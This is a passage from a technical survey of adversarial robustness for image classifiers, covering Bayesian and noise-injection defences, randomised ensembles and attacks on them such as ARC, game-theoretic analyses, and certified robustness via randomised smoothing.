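### Bayesian networks with adversarial training

A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for every weight instead of a single value. In Adv-BNN, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN* (Xuanqing Liu was first author of both this paper and the one on random self-ensemble), each weight has a learned mean $\mu$ and a learned spread:

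$$w = \mu + e^{s}\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, 1)$$

Learning a mean and a spread for each weight doubles the number of parameters. A penalty in the loss keeps the distribution of the weights close to a fixed normal distribution, so that training doesn't shrink the spread to zero. The rest of the loss is computed on adversarial examples. To classify an input, the defender averages the predicted probabilities over 10 to 20 draws of the weights.

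Liu and colleagues reported 45.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.035, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training. A Bayesian network without adversarial training gave no improvement. Their PGD attack drew new weights once per step, and running it for up to 1,000 steps on a subset of ImageNet changed accuracy little.

In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. He tested only on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, because the published code for the other datasets had problems. He also retuned the baseline, which was ordinary adversarial training.

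| Defence on STL-10 | Clean | ε = 0.035, one draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Adversarial training has no noise to average, so one column per budget is enough. Liu and colleagues claimed a gain of 10.2 points at ε = 0.035, from 27.4% to 37.6%. The better attack removes 7.3 points and the better baseline removes another 3.2, so no gain remains.

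That may slightly understate Adv-BNN's merits, because the retuned baseline became more robust by losing clean accuracy. At the smaller perturbation budget, Adv-BNN is as accurate as the baseline under attack and 6 percentage points more accurate on clean images. Training on the averaged attack makes a network slightly more robust than the baseline at both budgets, but Zimmermann thought the difference was small enough to come from the choice of settings.

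### Attacks that smooth the loss surface

Averaging over draws of the network gives a good gradient at one image. It does not help much if the gradient is quite different at the next image along. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, plotted the loss around an image for several noisy networks and found it rough. Their attack averages over $m$ nearby images as well as over $n$ draws of the network:

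$$g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_j(x + \eta_i),\, y\big), \qquad \eta_i \sim N(0, s^2 I)$$

Here $f_j$ is the network with its $j$-th draw of noise, and the attacker adds the $\eta_i$ regardless of what the defence does. Each step of PGD follows the sign of $g$ and requires computing $m \times n$ gradients.

They attacked parametric noise injection and three later methods on CIFAR-10. Learn2Perturb learns a separate noise strength for each parameter, SE-SNN adds noise only near the output, and weight-covariance alignment (WCA) learns noise that is correlated across channels.

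| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

For two of the four defences, running PGD for longer caused most of the drop in accuracy. Smoothing the loss surface also cut the accuracy under attack of k-winners-take-all, which has no randomness, from 48.2% to 30.7%, so networks without noise can have rough loss surfaces too.

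The figure for parametric noise injection is puzzlingly low, given that the method includes adversarial training. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training alone leaves a network of the same design with 46.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Either the noise did serious harm or the two groups' training and test settings differed. The result for parametric noise injection shows that the attack is strong, but it is a poor guide to how robust Rakin and colleagues' own networks were.

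### Noise in training and noise at inference

Most of these defences add noise during both training and inference. Noise in training changes the weights the network learns, and this effect remains if the defender later turns the noise off. Noise at inference makes the network's answers vary from run to run, and an attacker can try to average out this variation.

Liu and colleagues gave an argument for the first effect in their paper on random self-ensemble. If the noise $\epsilon$ is small and has mean zero, the average training loss is approximately

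$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[L_\epsilon\big] \approx L_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_\epsilon L_0\big)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss without noise. The second term measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the activations shift, so training on noise favours weights for which it curves less. They went on to equate this with limiting how fast the loss can change as the image changes. That step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, so the argument makes a benefit plausible without establishing one.

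Switching the noise off after training tests the idea directly. Rakin and colleagues did this for seven networks, five of which are in the table. All figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

| Network | Adversarial training alone | With learned noise, left on | With learned noise, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
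| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

If the noise had mainly regularised the network, the last column should show better results than the first. This is true only of ResNet-56, and of neither network left out of the table. The whole gain therefore depends on noise at inference for the other six networks, as does about three-quarters of the gain for ResNet-56 (4.7 of 6.2 points). The attack used to measure these gains did not average over the noise. The weights may have adapted to the noise and work less well without it, but that is not evidence that they are more robust.

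Adding noise only at inference fails because the network loses too much accuracy even on clean inputs. Random self-ensemble without noisy training had about 20% accuracy before any attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that noise with a standard deviation of just 0.02 could reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing unless it had been trained with noise.

*Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest separation of the two effects. The team trained networks on a graphics card running below its normal voltage, which causes small random arithmetic errors. They lowered the voltage from 1.031 to about 0.81 or 0.84 volts, the lowest at which training still finished reliably, and reported power savings of 34% to 39%. Nearly all the errors were in the fractional digits of a number, so each one was tiny, but they could affect every calculation in training.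 The finished network then ran at normal voltage, without noise.

Three small networks were each trained at normal and reduced voltage, with the same random seeds and starting weights, on digits and CIFAR-10. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the low-voltage networks were more accurate at every perturbation budget where either version classified any images correctly. This held for both ordinary and adversarial training, though with ordinary training the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three.

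Noise at inference cannot explain the gain, because an attacker has nothing to average out here. Gradient masking still could, because a network can learn a misleading gradient in training and Omidi and colleagues used only PGD to attack theirs. A gradient-free attack, or examples transferred from the normal-voltage networks, would help rule this out. The gain could also be luck, because even tiny errors can change the course of training. In Li and colleagues' experiments with TRADES, changing only the random seed could halve accuracy under AutoAttack. Omidi and colleagues call their results preliminary, which seems right.

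### How much protection inference noise can give

Running a network several times can improve robustness for reasons other than hiding the gradient. Lao and colleagues shift the image by a few pixels in each direction, then align and average the resulting features inside the network. They use every shift in a fixed range, so the method need not be random. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 46.4% to 55.2% when the attacker ignored the defence. When the attacker computed gradients through every shift, accuracy was 52.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. They give no AutoAttack result for the second attacker.

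Real randomness can also protect a network against an attacker with a perfect gradient, up to a limit. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that if a classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its input, an ℓ2 perturbation of length $a$ can lower its average accuracy by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

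For $a = \sigma = 1$ this is 38.3 percentage points, exactly the amount by which the accuracy of the single-draw classifier on the number line fell, from 69.1% to 30.9%. On CIFAR-10 they reported networks with over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to Gaussian noise added to a layer's activations, but $a$ is then the length of the perturbation when it reaches that layer. If the earlier layers stretch a perturbation from length 0.5 to length 5, the formula allows a loss of nearly 100 points with noise of 0.5. None of the four defences above puts a hard limit on this stretching, so their internal noise gives no useful guarantee.

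Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, try to give a network with internal noise a certified guarantee. They note that attacks that average over the noise have often defeated uncertified defences of this kind. Their network, HyCAS, draws fresh noise in training and at inference, but it also restricts the weights so that each block's output changes by at most twice as much as its input. If the whole network obeys that bound, and the highest average logit exceeds the next by $\Delta$, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than $\Delta/4$ can change the answer. The guarantee comes from the restriction on the weights, and averaging over the noise only preserves it. They report gains of up to about 3.1 points against strong attacks.

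Dhar and colleagues state that a stack of blocks obeys the same bound of 2 as a single block, but such bounds normally multiply, so two blocks could amplify a change fourfold and ten blocks 1,024-fold. The certificate for a deep network needs a further argument for why this does not happen.

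## Choosing at random among several networks

Instead of adding noise to a single network, a defender can train several separate networks and let chance decide which of them classifies each image. In such a randomised ensemble, network $f_i$ gives the answer with probability $\alpha_i$. The attacker knows the networks and the probabilities, but not which network will answer. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$, the chance of a right answer is

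$$A(\delta) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \mathbb{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

and the attacker looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes this smallest. An ordinary ensemble runs all its networks and averages their scores. A randomised ensemble runs only one network per image, however many it stores.

A defender who chooses at random among several networks hopes that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the others. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on the number line. An input at 0 has the label "negative", and the attacker can move it by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs below −0.5 "positive", and the other labels inputs above 0.5 "positive". Moving the input to −1 fools the first and moving it to 1 fools the second, so the attacker can always fool either classifier used alone. No single move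 fools both, so choosing between them by coin toss gives the right label half the time under attack.

In the full example, half of all inputs are negative and lie at 0, and the other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move every positive input to 0, where both classifiers output "negative". Over all inputs, accuracy under attack is 0% for either classifier and 25% for a coin toss between them. But a classifier that always outputs "negative" scores 50%. A random choice can therefore be more accurate under attack than every member of the ensemble but less accurate than some other fixed classifier.

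### The game-theoretic argument

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker picks a perturbation for every input. A pure equilibrium would be a fixed classifier and a fixed attack where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

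They proved that no pure equilibrium exists with two classes if attacks are penalised. In one version, the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each input moved. The attacker then moves only the inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. Once the nearby positive inputs have crossed, the strip they came from contains only negative inputs, so the defender does better by relabelling it negative. This changes the boundary, so the attacker needs a different attack.

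The second theorem turns this into a defence. It starts with any fixed classifier $h_1$ and the best attack on it, and defines $h_2$ as the best classifier against that attack. If the defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise, the attacker's return after subtracting the penalty is strictly lower than against $h_1$ alone, provided that $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$.

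The theorem relies heavily on that condition because adding $h_2$ creates new weaknesses. The attacker can now move some previously safe inputs to places where $h_2$ is wrong. Fooling only $h_2$ gains the attacker $1-\alpha$ but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the penalty of 0.3 exceeds the gain of 0.2, so the attacker leaves these inputs alone. An ordinary robustness test has no penalty for attacking, so $\lambda$ is 0, no $\alpha$ below 1 meets the condition, and the theorem does not apply.

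The theorem also assumes that the attacker does not randomise, but this matters less. Meunier and colleagues proved that against any randomised classifier, some non-random attack does as well as the best random one. They also proved that when both sides may randomise, the game always has an approximate equilibrium, even with no penalty on attacks. In their example, a defender who knew that the attacker always moved the input from 0 to 1 could switch to the classifier that is correct at 1. An attacker who moves the input left or right at random prevents this. The equilibrium result leaves open whether a fixed classifier could do as well as the best random choice.

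To test the idea, Pinot and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, made adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. They call this boosted adversarial training (BAT). The defence chose between the networks at random, using the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. To attack it, they followed the gradient of the average loss, as EOT does, but with only two networks they could compute the average exactly instead of sampling it.

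| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| BAT | 80% | 55% | 53% |

These gains are doubtful because an attacker could ignore the second network and run PGD on the first alone. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained one in the table, it would be right 42% of the time under this attack. Even if the second network never made a mistake, the ensemble would score at most 0.8 × 42% + 20%, or 53.6%. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 48% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both reported figures are higher, so the attacks on the whole ensemble were apparently weaker than attacks on one of its members.

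### When averaged gradients cancel

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained the weakness using linear classifiers with two classes. Let each member have the score $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, and let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. The gradient of the average cross-entropy loss is

$$g = -y \sum_i \alpha_i c_i w_i$$

where each $c_i$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for members that are less sure of the right answer. PGD therefore behaves as if it were attacking a single classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights. The ensemble may contain no such classifier, and where the members' weights point in opposite directions, they cancel.

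Take two networks that are equally likely to answer, with scores

$$f_1 = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 1, \qquad f_2 = -0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 1$$

The input is at the origin, its label is positive, and the ℓ2 budget is 1.5. Each network's boundary is a distance of 1 away, so the attacker can fool either one. But the horizontal parts of the two gradients cancel, and PGD moves straight down to (0, −1.5). Both networks score 0.1 there and are still right, so an evaluator would record 100% accuracy. At (−1.2, −0.9), which is also within the budget, the first network scores −0.5 and is wrong. The true accuracy under attack is 50%, because the nearest point that fools both networks is 1.67 away, outside the budget.

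More steps or restarts would not help PGD, because the average loss is 0.64 at (0, −1.5), which fools neither network, and only 0.60 at (−1.2, −0.9), which fools one. PGD would move away from the successful perturbation if it started there. The average loss is highest where both networks have low confidence, but accuracy falls only when a network's prediction changes. Averaging the logits, which strengthened attacks on random transformations, gives the same downward direction here.

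Each network's own gradient is perfectly usable in this example. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), therefore deals with the networks one at a time. At each step, the attacker:

1. takes the networks in order of probability, starting with the likeliest;
2. treats the network as linear near the current image and finds the shortest change that would cross its boundary;
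3. adds enough of that change to the current perturbation to fool this network, if the step size allows, and rescales the result to the step size;
4. keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's chance of a right answer does not rise.

In the example, the change for the first network leads directly to (−1.2, −0.9). Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the clean input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them whenever such a perturbation exists. It may not find the perturbation that fools the most members.

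They trained BAT ensembles of several designs and attacked them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The single network in each row is also the first member of that row's ensemble.

| Design | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on the average loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
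| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every ensemble attacked with ARC is less accurate than its first member attacked alone with PGD. For ResNet-20 the gap is about 5 points. Restarting PGD ten times and keeping the perturbation with the highest average loss raised the ensemble's accuracy slightly, to 62.95%, as the linear example would suggest.

The 5-point gap may exaggerate the harm, since the two scores come from different attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag later found that a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 42.0% under ARC, only about a point above this ensemble. But they also varied the probabilities, and the BAT ensemble always did best under ARC when the first network was used every time, so adding the second network didn't help.

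Training the members to have different weaknesses made the cancellation worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with a method called DVERGE. Each was right about 87% of the time on adversarial examples made against the others, but failed completely on examples made against itself. Choosing among the three at random gave an accuracy of 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC.

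### How much a random choice can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag's second paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), works out when mixing helps. Suppose an ensemble chooses between two networks with probabilities $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each one. Let $p$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either network but not both with the same perturbation. On those inputs, the attacker targets the network more likely to answer, which adds $p \cdot \max(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)$ to the ensemble's risk. The rest of the risk varies linearly with the probabilities. The minimum must therefore lie either at one end, where a single network always answers and the risk is $r_1$ or $r_2$, or at the kink in the middle, where both probabilities are one half.

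A random choice beats both networks exactly when $p$ is greater than $|r_1 - r_2|$. The best choice is then a fair coin, and the risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2 - p)$$

For example, if the attacker can fool each network on half of the inputs and $p$ is 20%, the coin toss reduces the risk from 50% to 40%.

BAT does badly by this rule because the attacker can fool its second network on every input. For the ResNet-20 ensemble, $r_1$ is about 54% and $r_2$ is 100%, so $p$ would have to exceed 46%. Since $p$ cannot be larger than $r_1$, the ensemble could never be more than 50% accurate under attack, whatever the probabilities of choosing each network. The 61.1% measured with PGD therefore cannot be its true accuracy under attack, and the finding that a split of about 90 to 10 was the single best choice cannot be correct either.

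For $M$ networks in order of increasing risk, the bounds on the ensemble's risk $r$ are

$$\min_k \frac{r_k}{k} \;\le\; r \;\le\; r_M$$

and no tighter bounds are possible from the individual risks alone. The upper bound means that a random choice is never worse than its worst member, which is not guaranteed when an ensemble averages its logits. The lower bound is very generous. Five networks with a risk of 58% each could in principle get down to 11.6%, if no perturbation ever fooled two of them. Real networks come nowhere near this, because adversarial examples made against one usually fool others too.

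Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method, BARRE. It trains each new network on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble, including the new network, so that no member is easy to attack. They tested it with a version of ARC on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using five networks for each of the first two designs in the table and four for the third.

| Defence | ResNet-20 | MobileNetV1 | ResNet-18 |
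|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 42.0% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Random choice among independently trained ones | 45.8% | 49.6% | 51.4% |
| BARRE | 47.4% | 49.9% | 52.1% |

Most of the gain comes from choosing at random among networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The main advantage is that this takes less computation than running every network. A BARRE ensemble of four ResNet-20 networks scored 46.4%, about the same as an ordinary ensemble of four (46.3%), with a quarter of the computation per image. These gains are more credible than BAT's because they were measured with ARC. However, ARC builds its perturbation greedily, one network at a time, so a better attack could still reduce the measured gains.

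### Whether a fixed classifier can do as well

In a 2023 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues generalised the condition for two networks by proving that the risk of any random mixture is the average risk of its members minus what they call the matching penny gap. At each input, this gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool using a separate perturbation for each, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In Meunier and colleagues' example, these shares are 1 and ½ at the input 0, so the gap is ½.

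The formula also covers noise, since a network with random noise in its input or weights is a mixture of infinitely many networks. In the earlier number-line example, adding noise to the input only shifts the boundary left or right. A single move to the left fools every version that the attacker can fool at all, so the gap is zero and adding noise cannot do better than using the best fixed boundary.

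With two classes, even a large gap does not make randomness necessary. The earlier theorem that some fixed threshold always does at least as well as the noisy classifier also applies to randomised ensembles. Here the fixed classifier is a weighted vote, which outputs "positive" if the networks that output "positive" have a large enough total probability. In Meunier and colleagues' example, a vote that needs only one of the two classifiers to output "positive" scores 0% under attack. A vote that needs both always outputs "negative" and scores 50%. Choosing between the classifiers by coin toss scores 25%, the average of those two scores.

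For the two linear networks with cancelling gradients, a rule that answers "positive" if either network does is right at the origin under every allowed perturbation, while choosing a network by coin toss is right only half the time. But the rule has to run all the networks, and a single network of the same design may be unable to reproduce it. The theorem therefore does not rule out that choosing at random saves a useful amount of computation.

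Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give a more general way to remove randomness. The defender draws $t$ sets of random values once, keeps them for good, and always returns the majority answer over those $t$ versions. Suppose the attacker can choose among $N$ versions of an image. With

$$t = \frac{100}{\gamma^2} \log\frac{N}{q}$$

the share of inputs that the attacker can fool is, with probability at least $1-q$, no more than $q$ plus the share on which the attacker could make the randomised classifier wrong with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma$ or more. In other words, if the randomised classifier is right clearly more than half the time under every attack on an input, the fixed vote is almost certain to be right there too.

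The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but $N$ is enormous for images. At ε = 8/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can take about 17 levels. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, the formula requires about 87 million draws.

Ahmadi and colleagues needed far fewer versions in their experiment, which used a defence that fills part of a network's first layer with random filters. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and took a vote. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this scored 63.0% under PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence, so fresh randomness gave no visible advantage. The comparison is not entirely fair, because it sets 11 separately trained networks against one. Both defences scored higher under AutoAttack (67.0% and 65.9%) than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so their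 true robustness is probably lower than these scores suggest.

### What the theory leaves standing

As the triangle of three inputs showed earlier, a random choice can beat every fixed classifier when there are more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) say that two inputs conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same point. A fixed classifier can protect only a set of inputs in which no two conflict. A randomised classifier can give each input a partial chance of a correct answer, as long as the chances add up to no more than 1 for any group of inputs that the attacker can move to the same point.

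Suppose five equally common inputs, all with different labels, form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A fixed classifier can protect at most two of the five, for an accuracy under attack of 40%. A randomised classifier can protect each input with probability one half, for an accuracy of 50%. This example needs more than two classes, because two labels would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of inputs.

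The advantage can be much larger. If ten inputs have ten different labels, and an attacker can move any two of them, but no three, to the same point, the best fixed classifier scores 10% under attack and the best randomised one 50%. As the number of classes grows, the difference approaches 50 percentage points. In all these examples the randomised classifier is right only half the time on each input, and at that accuracy Ahmadi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee for a fixed vote.

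The benefit of randomness also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, if every two inputs in a set can be perturbed to a common point, then all of them can. Randomness therefore would not help with the ten inputs or the triangle, though it still can with the ring. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that its advantage can also be close to 50 points under ℓ∞, but the examples are more complicated.

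Such cases are probably rare among photographs at the usual perturbation sizes. Two CIFAR-10 images conflict at ε = 8/255 only if no colour value differs by more than 16/255, and images that similar should rarely have different labels. Where no inputs conflict, some fixed classifier is perfectly robust, although nobody may know how to train it. The practical case for random choice therefore depends on the limits of the networks people can train and run. So far, random choice has added a few points of accuracy against an attacker who gets a single attempt, while requiring only one network to be run per input.

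## Randomised smoothing: a vote over noisy copies, with a guarantee

Nearly all the accuracies under attack given so far are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the majority answer. The share of copies that agree determines a distance within which no perturbation can change that answer.

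Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier $f$, which they call the base classifier, and define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon) = c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\epsilon$ is a list of independent normal random numbers, one for each pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, with probability $p_A$, and the runner-up label with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ still answers A after any perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

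$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because a standard normal number falls below 1.28 with probability 90%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.64 if $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, and 1.16 if $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including very large networks and classifiers that are themselves random. Other certified defences of the time did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the mathematics of differential privacy (a way of protecting personal data) to prove a guarantee for smoothing, but with a smaller radius. The radius above is the largest provable from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because for every longer perturbation there is some base classifier with the same two probabilities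 whose majority answer changes.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud centred on it, and an attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud. The defender knows only that a share $p_A$ of the original cloud gets the label A. The proof gives the smallest share of the moved cloud that could get the label A.

A's share falls furthest if the region labelled A contains points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the moved one. For two normal distributions with the same spread, how much rarer a point becomes depends only on how far back it lies along the direction of the attack. The worst possible region for A is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, which is a half-space. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.)

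For the half-space to contain a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, its boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ ahead of the image. Moving the image brings it closer to the boundary by the length of $\delta$, so A's share of the moved cloud is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With two classes, A keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which holds when $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more classes, the same argument also limits how much the runner-up's share can grow, and the radius is the smallest length of $\delta$ at which the two shares could be equal.

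A real network's regions are seldom half-spaces, so the smoothed classifier is usually more robust than the certificate guarantees, sometimes far more. For example, suppose a classifier on the number line is wrong only between −0.613 and 0.613, and the noise has $\sigma = 1$. The wrong interval is too narrow to win the vote anywhere, so no perturbation of any size can fool the smoothed classifier. But at the centre of the interval only 54% of noisy copies are classified correctly, so the certified radius there is just 0.1.

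### Estimating the radius by sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure for one image is to:

1. classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate A;
2. classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the label A;
3. compute from this count a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high;
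4. return A with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the lower bound for $p_A$, or abstain if the bound is not above one half.

The last step treats all the remaining probability as belonging to a single rival class, which can only make the radius smaller. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label A, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is $1.26\sigma$, compared with $1.28\sigma$ if $p_A$ were known to be 0.9.

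Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$, which gives these maximum radii:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ |

Each image has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate, which allows an average of up to ten across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The calculation assumes fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict, so it does not directly apply to a system that reuses the same noise for every image.

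In use, the system certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If that image has a certified radius of 0.5, the vote gives the same answer for every image within 0.5 of it, including the original if the attacker's change was no larger than that.

The proof requires each label's share to be calculated out of all the noisy copies, including any that the system discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence, and then use each label's share of the rest. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest get the label A, only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled A, and the proof applies to that 9%.

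Khilji and colleagues give an example on the number line with $\sigma = 1$. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it lands below −1 or above 1, and labels it by which side it lands on. For an input at −0.1, 57.6% of the copies it keeps are on the negative side, which would give a radius of 0.191. But the majority changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using the shares of all copies (18.4% and 13.6%) in the original formula gives exactly 0.1. They also found label changes inside the supposedly certified radii of a published system with a confidence filter.

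### The pocket on the line

In the earlier number-line example, the base classifier has a pocket of wrong answers between 0.60 and 0.65, only 0.1 from the input at $x = 0.5$. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, 30.9% of noisy copies of this input fall below 0 and 2.0% fall in the pocket. The remaining 67.2% get the right answer, so the certified radius is $\Phi^{-1}(0.672)$, or about 0.445.

The nearest input that the vote gets wrong is slightly further away, at a distance of 0.458. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the wrong answers, 32.8% of the total, all lie to the left of the input, with a boundary at about 0.055. The pocket is actually on the right, so an attacker who moves left towards the boundary moves the noisy copies away from the pocket. An evaluator who estimated the radius from 100,000 copies would typically certify about 0.43.

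### Averaging makes the gradient more usable

Gradient masking makes an attack fail even though adversarial examples still exist. A certificate rules out adversarial examples within the certified radius, so it holds against attackers who use gradients, substitute models, queries or methods nobody has invented yet. It also holds if the attacker knows the network, $\sigma$ and the whole procedure.

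Smoothing can restore a masked gradient. The step defence on the number line stopped PGD because its slope is zero. The average of that step over normal noise is $\Phi(x)$, which has a slope of 0.352 at $x = 0.5$, so PGD on this average moves directly to the boundary.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an alternative proof of the radius, based on the same averaging. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to a class, and let $G(x)$ be its average over the noise. The slope of $G$ in any direction is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.8/\sigma$, however sharply $F$ varies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change $G$ by at most 0.16. A finer version of the argument shows that $\Phi^{-1}(G(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. With two classes,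 this quantity starts at $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and must fall to 0 before the vote changes, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The gradient of the average also has a form that never uses the network's own gradient:

$$\nabla G(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}\, F(x+\epsilon)\right]$$

An attacker can estimate this by running noisy copies of the input forwards through the network and weighting each noise pattern by the resulting probability. The method works for the step function and for a network that returns only labels. Salman and colleagues found it a weak attack in practice, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

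Their stronger attack uses backpropagation and PGD. It averages the probability of the correct class over $m$ noisy copies, then takes the gradient of the loss of that average:

$$\nabla_{x}\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F(x+\epsilon_i)_y\right)$$

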